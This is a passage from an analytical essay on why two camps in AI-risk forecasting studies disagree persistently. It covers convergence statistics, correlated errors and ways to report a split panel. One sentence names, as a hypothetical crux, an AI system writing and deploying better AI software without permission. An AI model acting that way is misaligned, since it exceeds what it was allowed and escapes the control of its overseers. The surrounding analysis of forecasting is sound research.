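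Lasting disagreement therefore shows that at least one assumption failed, but it doesn't prove that anybody on these panels was irrational. The cause of the disagreement matters to anyone deciding how much to trust the forecasts.

### Five explanations

The two sides may not have exchanged everything they knew. One concerned participant in the 2023 study thought a clever combination of existing methods could be enough to produce superintelligence, but declined to say more "in a relatively public setting". Other knowledge, such as a researcher's feel for how quickly models improve, may be hard to express in a typed comment.

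They may also have started from different assumptions, as Lena and Marco did in the second version of the example. Or members of each camp may have herded toward one another, either during the study or over years of working in the same circles.

Karger and colleagues favor a psychological explanation for the lasting disagreement in the XPT. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they faced little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong.

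Finally, the camps may have understood the same arguments but trusted them to different degrees, in which case hearing the arguments explained again would not have changed their forecasts. Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if a long theoretical argument is sound and 0.05% if it isn't. Someone who gives the argument an even chance of being sound would put the risk at 25%, and someone who gives it one chance in 1,000 would put it at 0.1%. Those were the two camps' starting medians in 2023.

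The explanations make different predictions, though several of them overlap:

| Explanation | First private estimates | Spread within each camp | Gap between camps | Predictions of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexchanged information | Differ | Shrinks as people share | Shrinks with discussion | Improve with discussion |
| Different starting assumptions | Already far apart | Need not change | Stays about the same in log-odds | Can be accurate |
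| Herding inside each camp | More scattered than later ones | Shrinks | Stays or widens | Better for one's own camp |
| Confirmation-seeking | Far apart on distant questions | Need not change | Persists on distant questions | Too close to one's own view |
| Distrust of theoretical arguments | Far apart where data are scarce | Wide if trust varies | Shrinks after demonstrations, not after arguments | Can be accurate |

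### How much the gap shrank

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the original report on the XPT, described "minimal convergence". That is a fair description in log-odds, where the gap on extinction from AI shrank by 18%, but less so in percentage points, where it shrank by 52%. The 2023 study has the same ambiguity, and the result also depends on whether one uses medians or means:

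| Gap between skeptics and concerned | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Medians, in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| Means, in percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Means, in log-odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | 2% |

Percentage points are better for showing how far apart the camps' expected death tolls are. Log-odds are better for testing explanations of the disagreement because they measure how much evidence separates two people. A gap of 5.34 means the median skeptic, to reach the concerned group's median, would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one.

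The skeptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose slightly. Nine of the 11 skeptics changed their minds at least a little, with five raising their forecasts and four lowering them. A tenth raised a forecast only to correct a typo. Six of the concerned participants also changed their minds. The gap between the groups persisted because the skeptics' changes mostly canceled out, not because everyone ignored the discussion.

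Small changes of this kind are common in adversarial collaborations, including those about questions that researchers can study directly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had led them or their opponent to shift beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some in this last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. FRI's participants had little chance to reach that kind of compromise, because they were forecasting one event that either happens or doesn't.

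Changing the question narrowed the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics more than eight weeks of debate did. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. That gap is 3.84 in log-odds, about 28% smaller than the final gap on existential catastrophe. A good part of the disagreement, though less than half, is therefore about whether some people would survive and recover.

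The small reduction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the camps mainly lacked each other's information, since they had eight weeks to share it and could summarize each other's arguments. It also limits how much the panel as a whole could have herded. If everyone had moved a fifth of the way toward a common number in log-odds, the gap would have shrunk by a fifth. So even if herding caused all the narrowing between the medians, participants moved on average only about 8% of the way toward a common number in 2023 and 18% in the XPT, unless something else was pushing them apart. However, a persistent gap is not evidence for or against herding within each camp, because the distance between the medians would be the same if every expert had copied the median expert and every superforecaster the median superforecaster.

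### First estimates and the spread inside each camp

In the XPT's private first round, the experts' median was already 12 times the superforecasters', so herding during the tournament can't have created the gap. Herding could have happened earlier, among colleagues, but private first-round estimates aren't enough to distinguish that from different starting assumptions or years of reading different things. The first estimates in the 2023 study are even weaker evidence about the cause of the gap because FRI chose people who disagreed.

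The individual forecasts of the eleven concerned participants in 2023 did not clearly converge, although being drawn from one network and debating a common opponent might have pushed them toward a shared number. Their forecasts ranged from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end. The range shrank by about 14% when measured in percentage points but grew slightly in log-odds, from 3.8 to 3.9.

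The skeptics' estimates initially ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and later from 0.0001% to 2%. The width of the range in log-odds fell from 17.2 to 9.9, but nearly all of that drop came from the lowest estimate rising a thousandfold. If the skeptic who corrected a typo had given the lowest initial estimate, most of the apparent convergence came from that correction. Ranges are also a crude measure because they depend on only two people.

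Some members of the two camps were also closer together than the camps' medians suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data from the study list a skeptic with the alias Eve at 3%, while the least worried concerned participant began at 4%. Eve was much closer to that participant than to the skeptic who had answered one in a billion. By the end, the nearest members of the two camps were at 2% and 2.4%. "Skeptics" and "concerned" are useful labels for the medians, but they hide a good deal of disagreement within each group.

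A wide spread of forecasts doesn't rule out errors that a whole camp shares. The concerned participants' initial estimates of the risk differed 16-fold, yet they all agreed on the direction in which nine of the possible cruxes would move their forecasts. Seven, including a theoretical solution to alignment, would make them all less worried, and two, including an AI system that writes and deploys better AI software without permission, would make them all more worried. This agreement is what one would expect from people who share a model of the problem but disagree about the numbers to put into it, though it is weak evidence of that because some of the answers are obvious. The skeptics' answers were more mixed, and they more often said that an event would make no difference.

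### Two camps, about four judges

Nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate inside the XPT's two groups. Assume, purely for illustration, that any two people in the same group have errors with a correlation of 0.5. The first section's formula then gives the groups of 80 and 89 people these effective numbers of independent judges:

80 / (1 + 79 × 0.5) = 1.98

89 / (1 + 88 × 0.5) = 1.98

Each group is equivalent to about two independent judges. Far fewer than 80 of the participants were AI specialists, but this hardly changes the estimate, because 30 people with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.9.

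If errors correlate at 0.5 within each group but not between the groups, the whole tournament is worth about four independent judges. A panel of 169 people whose errors all correlated at 0.5 would be worth only two, so a panel with two separate groups can carry more information than one drawn from a single community. But the groups are unlikely to be fully separate, because everyone reads some of the same news about AI. If errors also correlate at 0.2 between the groups, the total drops to about 2.8.

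The same assumption changes what the gap between the camps means. If each person's error has standard deviation σ and all 169 people erred independently, the two groups' averages would typically differ by about 0.15σ by chance. A difference as large as σ would then be strong evidence that the groups differ systematically. But if errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the typical difference is about σ, so a large gap could arise simply because each camp has its own shared error. The gap would not show that either camp knows something the other doesn't, or which is closer to the truth.

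### Near questions, distant questions and other people's answers

Karger and colleagues base their confirmation-seeking explanation partly on the finding that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The experts and superforecasters as a whole also disagreed less about the near future. For example, the experts' median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, a modest difference compared with their eightfold gap on extinction.

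People who seek confirmation where nobody can check them would produce this pattern, but so would people who reason carefully from different assumptions. For example, someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2050s should give an unremarkable forecast for 2025 and an alarming one for 2100. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would need to know how each person expects the risk to build up over time.

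Other results fit the confirmation-seeking explanation less well. If the lack of feedback lets each camp drift toward the story it prefers, the camps should disagree at least as much about the next thousand years as about this century. In the 2023 study, their total forecasts for a broad set of bad outcomes were closer over the longer period, though this test is imperfect because the camps had different outcomes in mind. The concerned participants' response to GPT-4 is stronger evidence. None of them raised their forecasts after its release, although they could have read it as proof that they had been right, and three lowered theirs because of the public reaction.

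XPT participants' predictions of each other's forecasts offer stronger support, since the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Someone who is worried because of information that others lack should expect them to be less worried, so this result counts against private information as the source of the extreme forecasts. But ordinary projection would explain it equally well. The same test should apply to extreme skeptics. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion also faces no prospect of embarrassment, and Karger and colleagues' explanation includes no reason why only worried people would take advantage of that.

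The skeptics' distrust of theoretical arguments explains some details that the other explanations don't. FRI asked how forecasts would change if, by 2030, developers built a capable language model that would never describe violence, whatever the prompt, and supported this with robust theoretical reasoning. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 8%, and several members said the theoretical reasoning was what mattered to them. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.10%. One skeptic recalled discussing enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Another said that theories usually don't hold up against reality unless they have something like mathematics behind them.

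This distrust of theory is itself a kind of starting assumption, so the two explanations partly overlap. But someone with a low prior should respond to any good evidence, while someone who distrusts theory should respond only to particular kinds. The skeptics' conditional forecasts show the second pattern, since a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their median tenfold. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the concerned participants know plausible theories about technology have often failed, and that the skeptics know no reference class fits AI perfectly. The researchers could not say why each group still relies on its own way of reasoning despite knowing its weaknesses.

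### Whose change of mind would count

Among the questions that FRI expected to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each camp was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the XPT's median superforecaster would put extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their probability of existential catastrophe had halved. The table gives the groups' median answers:

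| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, they might not be convincing if they changed sides later. The concerned group gave superforecasters somewhat more credit, but much less than it gave alignment researchers.

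As a result, news about the alignment researchers would probably widen the gap between the camps. In the median pair by this measure, Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would go down to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and up to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire would not move. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, the expected gap rises from 30 points to about 33.

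Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for why peers matter so much. People may defer to their social or intellectual peers, which is close to herding. Or they may reason that if people whose judgment they trust have changed their minds by 2030, surprising new information must have emerged that would convince them too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely, but leave separating the two to future research.

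The answers in the table give it some support. If the superforecasters' median reached 5%, a skeptic who deferred to them would go to at least 5%, but the median skeptic would go only to 1%. A concerned participant who copied the researchers' change would halve 25% to 12.5%, but the group's median would fall to 6%, as if its members took the researchers' change of mind as a sign of real progress on alignment. This evidence is suggestive at best, because these are ten-minute forecasts and three of the five researchers could more than halve their estimates.

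Even the more favorable reading is a problem for independence. If all the skeptics wait for the same signal, their forecasts will move together when it comes, and an observer could mistake one discovery for many separate pieces of evidence. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters. If most superforecasters wait for the superforecasters' median to rise before raising their own forecasts, it can rise only after enough of them raise theirs on the evidence alone.

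### Reporting a split panel

Someone who needs to use these forecasts can report both camps, average them, or give one more weight. The choice affects the answer a great deal. The first column of numbers below combines the XPT's medians for extinction from AI (3% and 0.38%), and the second combines the 2023 study's final medians for existential catastrophe (20% and 0.12%):

| Method | XPT | 2023 study |
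|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Average in log-odds | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Three-quarters of the weight on the more worried camp | 2.3% | 15.0% |
| Three-quarters of the weight on the less worried camp | 1.0% | 5.1% |

Averaging makes sense when a calculation needs a single probability and there is no good reason to prefer either camp. If each camp has an even chance of being right, the simple average gives the correct expected number of deaths. Averaging in log-odds treats the two numbers as noisy readings of the same evidence, and so gives very low estimates more influence. In the 2023 study, the two averages differ sixfold. Anyone who publishes one of them should say which one it is and why they chose it.

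Taking the median of everybody's answers does not avoid the problem. In the 2023 study, the median would be 2.2%, between the answers of the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant. FRI recruited 11 people for each side, and a few more on one side would have moved the median into that side's range of answers.

Giving one camp more weight is attractive if it has earned more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found the XPT's experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which supports roughly equal weights. The experts did better on the AI questions, but participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower forecasts of risk, so someone could choose a measure that supports the camp they already prefer. The number of people in each group doesn't justify unequal weights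 either, if both groups amount to about two independent judges. For the XPT, at least, the choice of weights matters less than the eightfold gap between the camps might suggest, because moving from three-quarters of the weight on one camp to three-quarters on the other changes the estimate by a factor of 2.3.

Reporting both camps' estimates is the best default because it lets decision-makers see whether the disagreement affects their choice. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. It would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points on the skeptics' estimate and by 2 points on the concerned group's. A government that requires a reduction of at least 0.01 points can go ahead without deciding who is right. A government that requires at least 0.1 points has to decide which estimate to rely on, and an average would hide that the two estimates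 lead to different choices.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests going beyond single probabilities. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance instead of randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. If you know that one side has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET calls the lower figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility. The two camps' medians would not work as these figures, because they are typical opinions within each camp, not limits on what the evidence allows, and some participants gave much more extreme answers.

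A report on a split panel should therefore give each camp's first and last median, the spread of estimates within each camp, and how the organizers chose its members. Readers could then see whether the members' estimates converged during the study and how much of the split came from recruitment.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Different starting assumptions and distrust of theory fit the 2023 results best, but neither study was designed to test all five explanations against each other. Some of the data needed for that test may already exist, because the XPT collected forecasts at several stages, including one in which experts and superforecasters worked in separate teams. If the spread of forecasts within teams shrank during that stage, measured in log-odds among people who stayed to the end, then information or herding pulled teammates together. A future tournament could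 distinguish the two by randomly assigning people to see only their teammates' forecasts, only their reasons, both, or neither.

To test whether starting assumptions explain the disagreement, organizers could ask each participant how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if AI is headed for catastrophe than if it isn't. Two camps that give similar answers but very different forecasts must have started far apart. If their answers differ mainly on theoretical arguments, distrust of theory is the better explanation for the disagreement. Organizers could check whether that distrust is general by showing both camps old theoretical predictions about other technologies, with the names disguised, and asking which came true. The results would also give some evidence about whether the skeptics' distrust is justified.

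Testing whether unshared information explains the disagreement requires a different method. Organizers could give participants a confidential way to share what they won't post on a forum, then check whether people who read this material change their estimates.

Testing for confirmation-seeking requires tracking what people read as well as what they forecast. An online platform can record which arguments each participant opens, and organizers could offer some participants a prize for the best case against their own position. If Karger and colleagues' explanation is right, people will read more selectively on questions about 2100 than on similar questions about next year. Researchers could also check whether the most worried participants' overestimates of other people's forecasts shrank once they could see those forecasts. If the error persisted, it would be hard to blame on a lack of information.

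For the question about peers, FRI could ask participants to imagine that the superforecasters' median has risen to 5%, and tell half of them to assume that no new evidence about AI has appeared. Anyone in that half who would still raise their forecast is deferring to their peers.
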